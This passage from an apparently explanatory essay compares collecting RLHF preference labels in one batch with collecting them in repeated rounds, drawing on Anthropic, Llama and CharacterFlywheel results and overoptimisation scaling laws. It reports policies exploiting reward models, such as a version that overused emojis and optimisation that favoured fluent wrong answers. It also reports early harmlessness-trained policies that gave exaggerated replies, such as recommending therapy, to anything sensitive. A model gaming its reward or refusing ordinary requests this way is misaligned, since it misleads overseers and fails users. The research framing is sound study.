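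The rounds seem to have helped. In a comparison with equal numbers of labels, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on a mixture that included the later labels. But the rounds didn't fully solve the problem. The final reward model scored the crowdworkers' preferred response higher on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from the best-of-*N* stage, and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. The reward models' scores also didn't predict how strongly crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of that mismatch to distribution shift, even after five weeks of collecting labels to reduce it.

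New labels can also correct only the mistakes that labellers notice. In one test, Bai and colleagues gave the reward models two human-written answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models scored the inaccurate answer much higher. They may have done so badly because all the answers in their training data came from language models.

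Repeated rounds let people label a policy's polished but wrong answers once it starts giving them, but this corrects the errors only if the labellers notice them. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If the same crowdworkers labelled another 20,000 responses, they would probably reward the same errors. Fixing this requires better-informed labellers or more time for each label, whichever model's responses they read.

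### Rounds at Meta

Meta has published three accounts of preference training in rounds. For Llama 2's chat models, the team received new labels every week and trained five versions over several months, using reinforcement learning or a simpler substitute for it. The dataset grew to 1,418,091 comparisons. The team wanted responses that were varied as well as recent, so each comparison paired responses from two variants of the model, generated with different amounts of randomness. They included each new model and its predecessor in the next batch of labelling, so they could see whether the new model was better without collecting extra labels.

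The Llama 2 team wrote that the reward model was meant to learn people's preferences about Llama 2's own responses. But they found no harm in keeping the open-source comparisons, most of which were between texts Llama 2 hadn't written, and thought these might make the reward model harder to exploit. This suggests that a label keeps much of its value when the response comes from a different model. That is still compatible with the case for repeated rounds, because such labels can be useful without being sufficient.

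Training only on the latest model's responses also caused forgetting. Until the fourth version, the team trained the policy by rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning it on best-of-*N* responses. They trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. After they added the best responses from all earlier versions, they reported that performance improved considerably. Reusing old responses is different from reusing old labels, but both protect against forgetting.

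To check for overoptimisation, the *Llama 2* team scored their models with a second reward model trained on open-source comparisons. They saw no sign that scores were rising while quality fell, and suggested that the repeated updates "may be helping to prevent this". This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare their models with a policy optimised as much against a reward model trained on the first batch. The later versions were also trained using more labels. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data at the end of the project, so more labels of any kind would probably have produced some of the progress.

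*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for the next generation, each with new preference labels and new data for supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't give the number of comparisons, but reports that 82% were on general English, 7% on coding, 6% on reasoning and tools, and 5% on other languages. After each round, the team put several models into the labelling interface and asked people to compare responses from two of them. They trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but the policy, using DPO, mainly on the most recent batches, so that the training pairs would resemble the responses of the policy they were optimising.

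DPO in rounds combines two of the designs from the earlier table. The outer loop is the policy's only source of fresh responses, so the team has a stronger reason to use recent batches than it would with PPO. In Llama 3, the reward model was also used to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

The team asked labellers how much better the preferred response was, and discarded pairs marked as only slightly or marginally better. In Anthropic's project, the responses became harder to tell apart in later rounds. If the same happened here, a later round would have produced fewer usable labels for the same amount of work, which a simple count of comparisons does not show.

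*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what new batches do to a reward model, though it comes from a product with very different aims. The paper describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters in Meta's chat apps. The team started with Llama 3.1, tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and deployed eight more by April 2025. In week-long trials with randomly assigned users, seven of those eight increased engagement.

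During this period, they repeatedly added a new batch of comparisons and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. They tested each reward model on every batch, including those they collected later. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model agreed with the labellers, for labels on the last response in a completed conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

| Latest labels in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
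|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% of the time on the next month's batch. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 percentage points, while accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for comparisons that labellers made during their own chats with a character. On those batches, the reward models' accuracy was close to chance before training on them, at 50% to 55%, and rose to 63% to 67% afterwards.

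If the test comparisons were separate from the training ones, these figures rule out some simpler explanations. The final reward model did about as well on December's batch as on September's, so the newer batches weren't inherently harder to predict. The improvement also depended on which labels were added, not just how many. Adding October's labels raised accuracy on October's batch by 15 points but made no difference on November's. November's labels raised accuracy on December's batch from 55.5% to 61.9%, but adding December's own labels produced a further gain twice as large.

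It's harder to say what had changed between batches. Nie and colleagues kept their instructions to labellers largely the same, but the users' messages were new and the product was gaining features. The responses came from a pool of models, and some were rewrites by a model following expert-designed prompts, so the latest policy wasn't the only source. The table shows that this reward model needed recent labels to judge recent conversations, but not how much of that need came from changes in the policy.

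A policy can still exploit a reward model after many rounds of labelling, as the twelfth version did. The reward model rated it better than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When Nie and colleagues deployed it, the number of people using the product hardly changed, and those who used it engaged 2.9% less. The model had also begun using far more emojis. The team concluded that they had trained it too hard against the reward model and decided to keep the win rate below 65% in future, ideally around 60%. They also changed the labelling guidelines and the training data to reduce the emojis, and the next three versions did better.

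After eleven earlier versions, the team still didn't have a reward model that was safe to optimise without limit. Working in rounds helped because they could find the fault in one version and correct it in the next. They still had to restrain each training run, as a developer with a single batch does.

### When the goal changes

A developer may need new labels even if the reward model still scores every response perfectly by the standards it was trained on. Users may start asking for different things, or the developer may add a feature or notice a fault that nobody had thought to ask labellers about. These reasons for collecting labels over time don't depend on the policy moving away from the supervised model.

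The Llama 3 team gave labellers more complex prompts as the model improved, especially in areas where it lagged. Nie and colleagues added image generation, first when users asked for a picture and later when the model predicted that one would improve the conversation. Labels collected before this change gave no information about whether a picture suited a particular moment. Nie's team also found that their model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and that the reward model was biased towards the English replies. They collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and changed the data for fine-tuning and DPO. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

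Sometimes the problem is the question labellers are asked. For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses, to explore how the model could go wrong. Earlier in the project, many policies trained on these labels gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The labels had taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future. A larger first batch with the original question would have had the same problem.

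The two reasons for repeated rounds differ in which responses need labels. To address distribution shift, the new labels have to be on the trained policy's responses, but if the goal has changed, they can be on any responses that show the new distinction. For the Hindi fault, any model that could reply in both Hindi and English would have produced useful pairs. A developer whose goal may change should keep part of the label budget for later, but needn't spend it on the latest policy's responses. Changing goals are much less of a reason for repeated rounds if the task is fixed, as it would be for a tool that only summarises news articles.

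Developers can also refresh the prompts without buying labels. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice, once with prompts from conversations with the latest deployed model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier ones. Each prompt was an unfinished conversation that included the model's earlier replies, so the prompts changed whenever the model did. In a trial with users, the newer prompts led to 10.6% deeper engagement and 1.6% broader engagement. Some of the improvement that teams attribute to repeated rounds may therefore come from newer prompts, which a developer can use with a reward model from a single batch.

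Developers can also reduce some faults without labels. The Llama 3 team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in their early data, and wrote rules to filter or rebalance it. Nie and colleagues similarly used a program to remove overused phrases such as "OMG" from their training data, which reduced repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%. Rules work when a program can recognise the fault, but people usually have to judge whether a reply is tactless or condescending.

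### How much common practice proves

Repeated rounds are common at large companies, but that is weaker evidence of their benefit than it seems, because companies would have good reasons to work this way even if labels on an old model's responses were just as useful. Labels arrive over weeks or months, and a team trying to improve a product won't wait for all of them before training. Once the team has a newer model, using it to generate the next responses takes little extra work. Lambert, who advises developers on buying preference data, remarks that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented".

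The projects also aren't independent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* presents its six rounds as following Llama 2, and CharacterFlywheel started with Llama 3.1 and borrowed Meta's names for the stages of training. The three projects could reflect one company's decision to keep a method that had worked. Their progress charts can't isolate the effect of labelling the latest policy's responses, because the prompts, the number of labels and often the training recipe changed between versions too.

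## How far training moves the model from the responses that were labelled

The two sides disagree about how far a trained policy moves from the responses people have judged. Arithmetic can settle part of this disagreement, because the penalty's weight limits how much more common a response can become, and the batch size determines how rare a response can be before labellers are unlikely to see it.

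### Where the best policy ends up

A short derivation shows why the best possible policy rescales the supervised model's probabilities by e^(*r*/β). For a single prompt, left out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

Since *r* equals β log e^(*r*/β), the score can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

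The values in the bottom half of that fraction don't sum to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy, π*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, and KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. PPO only approximates π*, but a better optimiser wouldn't remove the reward model's errors. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* assumes an optimiser that reaches π* exactly and still predicts overoptimisation, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for some responses.

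The formula also shows when a penalty keeps the policy close to the batch. If scores run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as common as it was under the supervised model. At β = 1 the limit is 2.7, so the supervised model's responses are a good sample of what the trained policy will write. At β = 0.02, which was in the best range for InstructGPT, the limit is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to restrict the policy much.

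With a light penalty, a small error in the reward model's scores can have a large effect. Suppose the supervised model gives some type of response once in 100,000 responses, and the reward model scores that type slightly above all other responses, which it scores equally. The type makes up half of π*'s responses once its score is 11.5β higher than the others. At β = 0.02 that is 0.23 points, a gap at which the reward model predicts that people would prefer the type to another response only 56% of the time. An error that small would be hard to notice in a test of the reward model's accuracy.

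### What a batch can cover

A batch covers a policy if it contains enough responses like the policy's that the reward model can score the policy's responses reliably. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 pairs of responses, or 20,000 responses, all from the supervised model. The table lists types of response from common to rare, and shows how often labellers should expect to see each type and how far a policy has to move from that model to give it half the time.

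| Probability under the supervised model | Expected number in the batch | Chance that the batch has none | Least KL divergence for a policy that gives the type half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | Almost zero | 2.8 nats |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 14% | 3.9 nats |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 82% | 5.1 nats |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 98% | 6.2 nats |

The last column comes from the definition of KL divergence. If the probability of the type goes from *p* to one half, the divergence is at least ½ log(0.5/*p*) + ½ log(0.5/(1 − *p*)). Any other changes to the policy can only add to this.

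Even 20 examples may not be enough to show whether people prefer a type of response. If people prefer the type 60% of the time, it should win about 12 of its 20 comparisons, but a type that people neither like nor dislike would win at least 12 by chance a quarter of the time. The reward model can also learn from other responses that share some of the type's features, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine how accurately the model will score the type.

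When a type of response is ten times rarer, a policy needs to move only about 1.15 nats further to produce it half the time, but labellers need ten times as many labels to see it as often. A developer who wanted 20 examples of a one-in-100,000 type would have to label a million pairs. A bad habit can also matter when it appears in fewer than half the responses, and a policy can produce the one-in-100,000 type 10% of the time after moving only 0.8 nats.

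Real training runs often allow enough divergence for this. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 and 10 nats on their style tasks. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the divergence in Anthropic's PPO runs could exceed 25 nats. If a policy changed only how often it gave one type of response, 25 nats would be enough to raise that type from a probability below one in 10²² to half of all responses.

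But a policy that can move far enough to reach unlabelled responses won't necessarily produce them, or do badly if it does. The style policies moved far enough to reach types missing from their batch, yet early labels worked about as well as later ones. Divergence also adds up over a response, so a policy that slightly changes its choice of each word can move many nats over a long answer without saying anything new. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting its reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

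*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* reports an average divergence of 456.4 nats between two of Google's Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 2 billion, as evidence that coverage probably fails for language models. This figure has the same problem, because divergence can be large even when two models give the same answers in different words. It does show why another model's labelled responses may be a poor sample of what a policy would write, but the two models were trained separately, so it is weak evidence of how far a policy moves from its own starting point.

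### Best-of-*N* as a mild form of optimisation

Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* responses moves the policy much less than most reinforcement-learning runs do. Take a response that scores higher than a fraction *u* of the supervised model's responses. Best-of-*N* selection makes it *N*·*u*^(*N*−1) times as common, because the other *N* − 1 samples all have to score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

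$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence is about 1.8 nats for *N* = 16 and only 5.9 for *N* = 1,000. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* treats the formula as an upper limit that is usually well above the true value.

Best-of-*N* sampling can make a response at most *N* times as common, because *u* is at most 1. Best-of-16 raises a one-in-100,000 type of response to at most 16 in 100,000. At that rate, 20,000 labelled responses would contain about three. Even if the reward model always ranked that type first, a developer would need about 69,000 samples per prompt to get it half the time. People who label best-of-*N* responses, as in the second stage of Anthropic's project, see the effects of mild optimisation, but they may miss habits that appear only after a long training run.

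### Measuring overoptimisation against a stand-in for people

These calculations show what a policy could do, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as training continues. People couldn't have labelled enough responses for this, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. It compared pairs of responses from the initial policy and always chose the one it scored higher.

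The researchers made 100,000 of these labelled comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They trained policies against the smaller models with PPO or used them to choose the best of *N* responses, and scored the results with the gold model. They labelled only the initial policy's responses, before training, so they tested the single-batch pipeline.

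The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, using the distance *d*, which is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted to the data. In both formulas, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the responses at first, and β describes how strongly the improvement fades as the policy moves away. Neither β is the penalty's weight. In the second formula, the gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

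Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then found that it also fitted data they collected later, up to *N* = 60,000, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve had about twice the error. DPO policies also got worse after moving too far, even though DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit.

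Reward models with more parameters allowed the policy to move further before the gold score fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β decreased steadily as the models grew. A larger reward model can therefore provide part of the benefit expected from later labels.

More labels also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more labels improved all of them, and larger models usually improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training once on 8,000 improved it substantially.

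The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. In this setting, starting from a better supervised model didn't allow longer training on a single batch of labels before the gold score began to fall.

The KL penalty was also less useful than the case for a single batch suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it stopped the policy earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so a developer could have done as well by ending the run sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Developers also can't assume that a safe distance for one method is safe for another, because PPO diverged far more than best-of-*N* for the same improvement.

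Their example of a riddle illustrates these averages. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the researchers used a 12-million-parameter reward model to choose among responses. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but the tornado response had a gold score of −0.34.

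The best of 30,000 responses was about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The score is "gold" only in the sense that the researchers treated it as the truth. A drop in the gold score shows that the small reward model's scores no longer match the large one's, but the two models may share errors that people would notice. The labels also contained no random mistakes, unlike human labels. The shape of the curves is probably more reliable than the exact distance at which they turn down.

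### What more rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. Suppose a policy moves a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers *d*/*k*, so the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\log k)$$

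Training in *k* rounds gains β_RL · *d* · log *k* more than a single round over the same distance. A second round adds 0.69 times β_RL · *d*, a third adds another 0.41, and a sixth adds 0.18. This extra gain is proportional to the distance, so further rounds add less when the policy stays near the supervised model. On this estimate, both sides could be right about their own projects, because a developer with a strong penalty would gain little from a second round, while one who lets the policy move a long way would gain a lot.

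The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as accurate around its starting policy as the first was around the supervised model. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their training runs, where the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew steadily.

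Constant α and β are hard to reconcile with a fixed label budget. If a developer splits 30,000 labels evenly over three rounds, the first reward model has only 10,000, and Gao and colleagues found that fewer labels gave lower gold scores. The third reward model can use all 30,000, but only if labels on the earlier policies' responses are still useful. The formula better describes a developer who buys a full new batch every round, so it combines the benefit of newer responses with the benefit of more labels.

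The formula also gives impossible answers when the number of rounds is large. With enough rounds over a fixed distance, it predicts unlimited improvement. If the developer instead continues each round until the gold score peaks, it predicts that every round adds the same amount, so ten rounds produce ten times the gain of one. Real responses can't keep improving at that rate, so at some point α must fall or β must rise. Gao and colleagues say the estimate can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they left testing it to future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* later measured such curves over several rounds.

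Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward model error. The first is ordinary noise, which they associate with α. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, choosing responses by score delivers only half the improvement that the scores suggest, even on responses just like those in the batch. By their estimate, repeated rounds are no better than a single batch at reducing this error, though more labels of any kind should reduce it. They associate β mainly with errors on responses unlike the labelled ones, where rules such as "longer answers are better" stop working.

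### How many labels a longer move needs

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule linking the number of labels to the distance a policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons and allows a divergence of *K* nats. In the simplest case, where every response could answer every prompt, the average improvement in true reward can't exceed

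$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}$$

The bound comes from two limits. Moving the policy *K* nats can gain at most σ√(2*K*), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average, and the policy can't do better than the best compared response. Allowing more divergence than log(1 + 2*M*) therefore has no benefit, and with an imperfect reward model it risks overoptimisation.

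With 10,000 comparisons, the useful divergence is about 9.9 nats, and with 30,000 it is about 11. Tripling the number of labels raises the highest possible gain by only about 5%. Doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of labels, from 10,000 to about 100 million. A developer who wants the policy to move much further than its first batch supports can't realistically do so by enlarging that batch.

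Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed model and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line.

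The experiment is good evidence of sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A plain log *M* curve explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, though it did measurably worse with the larger reward models. The researchers added labels by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the improvement may have come from seeing more kinds of question rather than rarer responses. They also used the gold scores to decide how many samples to choose from, which a developer couldn't do in practice. They used best-of-*N* and a reweighting of sampled responses, and didn't train a policy.

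The result alone doesn't justify repeated rounds. The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, and the paper leaves adaptive collection, where earlier labels influence later pairs, to future work. The upper limit seems to hold even without that assumption. If rewards are independent, the first 10,000 labels contain no information about which unlabelled responses are good, so a second round also has to search without that information. Choosing pairs adaptively, for instance by running a knockout tournament, could still use the labels more efficiently, but it couldn't raise the limit.

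Later rounds can do better than this only if reward models generalise, because after the first round the policy must be better than chance at producing good responses that nobody has labelled yet. The case for a single batch also relies on generalisation. Another round is most useful when the reward model generalises well enough to lead the policy to promising responses but not well enough to score them accurately.

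### What theory proves about the two plans

Other theoretical work allows for generalisation. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that a response's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Preference training only has to learn the weights, so a batch can cover a response it doesn't contain, as long as the labelled pairs differ in the relevant features. For example, some pairs that differ in length and others that differ in politeness can together teach the reward model to score a long, polite answer.

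The paper proves that a suitable algorithm can use a fixed batch to learn a policy that performs close to any chosen policy, up to an error that depends on how well the batch covers the chosen policy's responses. The algorithm has to use conservative rewards, which lower the scores of responses the reward model is unsure about. If the batch covers the best policy's responses well, a single round is enough to come close to that policy's performance, and the batch doesn't need to cover all the bad responses. If coverage is poor, the guarantee is weak, although the resulting policy may still be good.

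*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* proves a similar result without assuming that each response has a single true score, so the result also covers people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed also grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which measures how wrong a preference model could be about the target policy's responses while still fitting the batch.

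The paper argues that this coefficient is probably enormous for language models, because training can make responses more than e²⁵ times as common. But that ratio measures only the change in how often exact responses appear. If the preference model generalises well, the coefficient can be small even when the ratio is huge.

Assuming fixed weights can also make coverage look better than it is. A reward model with one weight for headers could estimate that weight accurately from the pairs in the header experiment by Geng and colleagues. It would then score a response with 81 headers above one with three, even if readers found the 81-header response unusable.

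For repeated rounds, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a developer can come close to the best policy without assuming anything about the coverage of an initial batch. In each round, one response comes from the best policy so far and the other from a second policy. The algorithm chooses the second policy so that the reward model is as uncertain as possible about how the two compare, but excludes policies that have moved too far for the extra information to be worthwhile. Sampling both responses from the latest policy wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions, because that policy might never produce the responses that would correct it.

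The number of labels this requires grows with the square of the number of features, and the number of rounds grows too. With 100 features, the theorem requires several hundred rounds, compared with the five or six in the projects at Anthropic and Meta. There is also no exact way to measure uncertainty in a neural network. The paper suggests practical substitutes, including best-of-*N* and pairing models from different points in training, which is close to what those companies did to keep their responses varied.

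*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that encourages exploration without measuring uncertainty. It adds a term to the reward model's loss that favours reward models under which a better policy would be possible, so the policy tries responses that might be good. A theorem shows that if the policy is updated after each comparison, its average shortfall from the best policy after *T* comparisons shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*. The theorem doesn't require an initial batch that covers the best policy.

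Coverage still matters indirectly, because the bound includes a factor of e^(2*r*ₘₐₓ + *r*ₘₐₓ/β), where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward the method allows for. The term *r*ₘₐₓ/β is the same quantity that limited how much more common a response could become. With *r*ₘₐₓ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 163,000. Since the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, the theorem guarantees an average shortfall below 1 only with more than 20 billion labels. Real training may do far better, but the guarantee is too weak to help plan a project of ordinary size.

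A refinement by Li and Yan, also described by Chen and colleagues, avoids this exponential factor by comparing responses from the two most recent policies and updating the exploration term as the policy changes. The proof covers a simpler problem with a fixed set of options and no generalisation between them. At β = 0.1, the method's average shortfall shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*T*. The choice of policies to compare can therefore greatly affect the theoretical guarantee, even when every comparison comes from a recent policy.

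None of these guarantees shows that repeated rounds beat a single batch with the same number of labels. Each limits how badly a particular method can do, but the method with the weaker guarantee may still do better in practice. The choice is hardest when the first batch already covers the best policy well, because both plans should then work. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* considers this case with a later set of labels about as large as the first. Its method compares responses from the latest policy with those from a fixed reference, usually the supervised model.

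The paper argues that the new labels should still help because each policy is closer to the best one than the supervised model was, so labels on its responses cover the best policy more thoroughly. That is plausible, but the final bound includes only the coverage from the first batch, so it doesn't show how much the later labels help.

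## Whether later labels are worth more than extra first-round labels

The proofs don't show which plan makes better use of 30,000 labels, so a developer has to rely on experiments. Most published experiments can't show this either, because their later rounds add more labels as well as newer responses.

### What has to stay the same

When researchers compare two plans with the same number of labels, it matters whether they count only the labels used to fit the last reward model or all the labels collected. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 pairs in each of three rounds and fits the last reward model only to the third batch. That reward model has learned from as many labels as the first round's, so comparing the two isolates the effect of which policy wrote the responses. But training the policy that wrote the third batch required the first 20,000 labels. Someone deciding how to collect 30,000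 labels needs a comparison in which both plans collect and use all 30,000.

Other differences can also affect the comparison. Later rounds often use newer prompts, which improved Nie and colleagues' product even without new labels. Labellers gain experience, and their instructions change. Both final policies should start from the same supervised model, and each should stop training at its own best point, because one reward model may stay accurate for longer than the other. Each plan needs several training runs, since two runs with the same labels can produce quite different results.

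The experiments with human labels meet only some of these conditions, partly because of the cost. Researchers who used simulated labels could have met all of them, but they were mostly studying other questions.

### Style tasks and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two plans directly, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model continued book excerpts for 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming for either positive sentiment or descriptive writing. One policy learned from 5,000 labels on the original model's continuations, and another, the online policy, learned from 5,000 labels collected throughout its training. Labellers then compared the two policies on 1,024 new excerpts, with three people voting on each. The policies tied 50–50 for positive sentiment, and the online policy won 52–48 for descriptive writing.

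Extra first-round labels didn't help much either. A policy trained on 20,000 labels of the original model's outputs beat one trained on 5,000 by only 52–48 for sentiment and 53–47 for description. The first 5,000 labels seem to have been nearly all the reward model could use, so adding more in either round would not have made a visible difference. The tie is good evidence that tasks this simple don't need a second round, but we can't infer much from it about the value of later labels when labels are scarce.

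There was more left to learn in summarisation, where the online policy beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, with 60,000 labels each. Each test used 1,024 texts, so the choice of texts adds a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, not the 64% in its results, and doesn't explain the difference.

Chance differences between training runs are a bigger concern. Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of how large these differences were, because repeating runs with human labellers is expensive, but their other results give some idea. The table shows how often labellers preferred the policy trained on 60,000 online labels to each of three others.

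| Compared with a policy trained on | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained on half as many labels, by 60% to 40%. Extra labels are unlikely to have done that much harm, so a gap of this size can probably arise by chance, and 64% isn't much further from an even split. The finding is more credible because online labels did better on both datasets, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single such result.

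Automatic scores are no clearer. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. On news articles, the average ROUGE score was 28.7 with online labels and 25.6 with offline ones, but Ziegler and colleagues say the gap may be "largely noise". The policy trained on 15,000 online labels scored 29.6 and the one trained on 30,000 scored 27.0, so here too the policy with fewer labels sometimes scored higher. On Reddit posts, the gap between online and offline labels was only 0.1 points.

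If the effect is real, the starting model may explain much of it. These runs began with a model that had no supervised fine-tuning on summaries. When the researchers checked 30 of its summaries from each dataset, only six of each 30 made no unsupported claims. If each summary's accuracy was independent of the others', about 41% of the groups of four that labellers saw in the first batch contained no accurate summary. Labellers who read a later policy's summaries had much better ones to choose from. In this respect the experiment is closer to the Atari runs that started with untrained agents than to the usual pipeline.

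A model fine-tuned on example summaries was accurate in 8 of 30 cases on Reddit posts and 19 of 30 on news articles. A first batch of summaries from that model would probably have been more useful for training the reward model, at least on news. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy starting from the fine-tuned model, but they didn't report an offline version.

The labellers' preference for copied text also affects how to interpret the 64% figure, because labellers from the same company, with the same instructions, judged the finished policies. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the online policy's output on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

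Later labels therefore helped the policy learn what these labellers rewarded, which was only partly what the researchers wanted. The researchers did want accurate summaries, and the online policy was better at producing them. Because it copied whole sentences, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, while the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

The two summarisation policies may also have moved different distances from the original model. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed the KL penalty's weight, at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news, rather than setting a target divergence. They report that runs with the same weight can end at quite different divergences, so one policy may have stopped closer to the divergence at which it performs best.

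The labelling conditions were more equal because the researchers, who originally expected to need online collection, had the labelling company return even the offline labels quickly. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes a practical advantage of the offline plan, which is time to check the labels before using them.

### Anthropic's mixed dataset

Anthropic's weekly rounds provide a second test with human labels, on a far more capable model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the weekly labels to earlier policies trained without them. The researchers cautioned that the newer policy had about 20% more labels and that they had improved the training settings in the meantime, including doubling the length of text that the reward model trained on.

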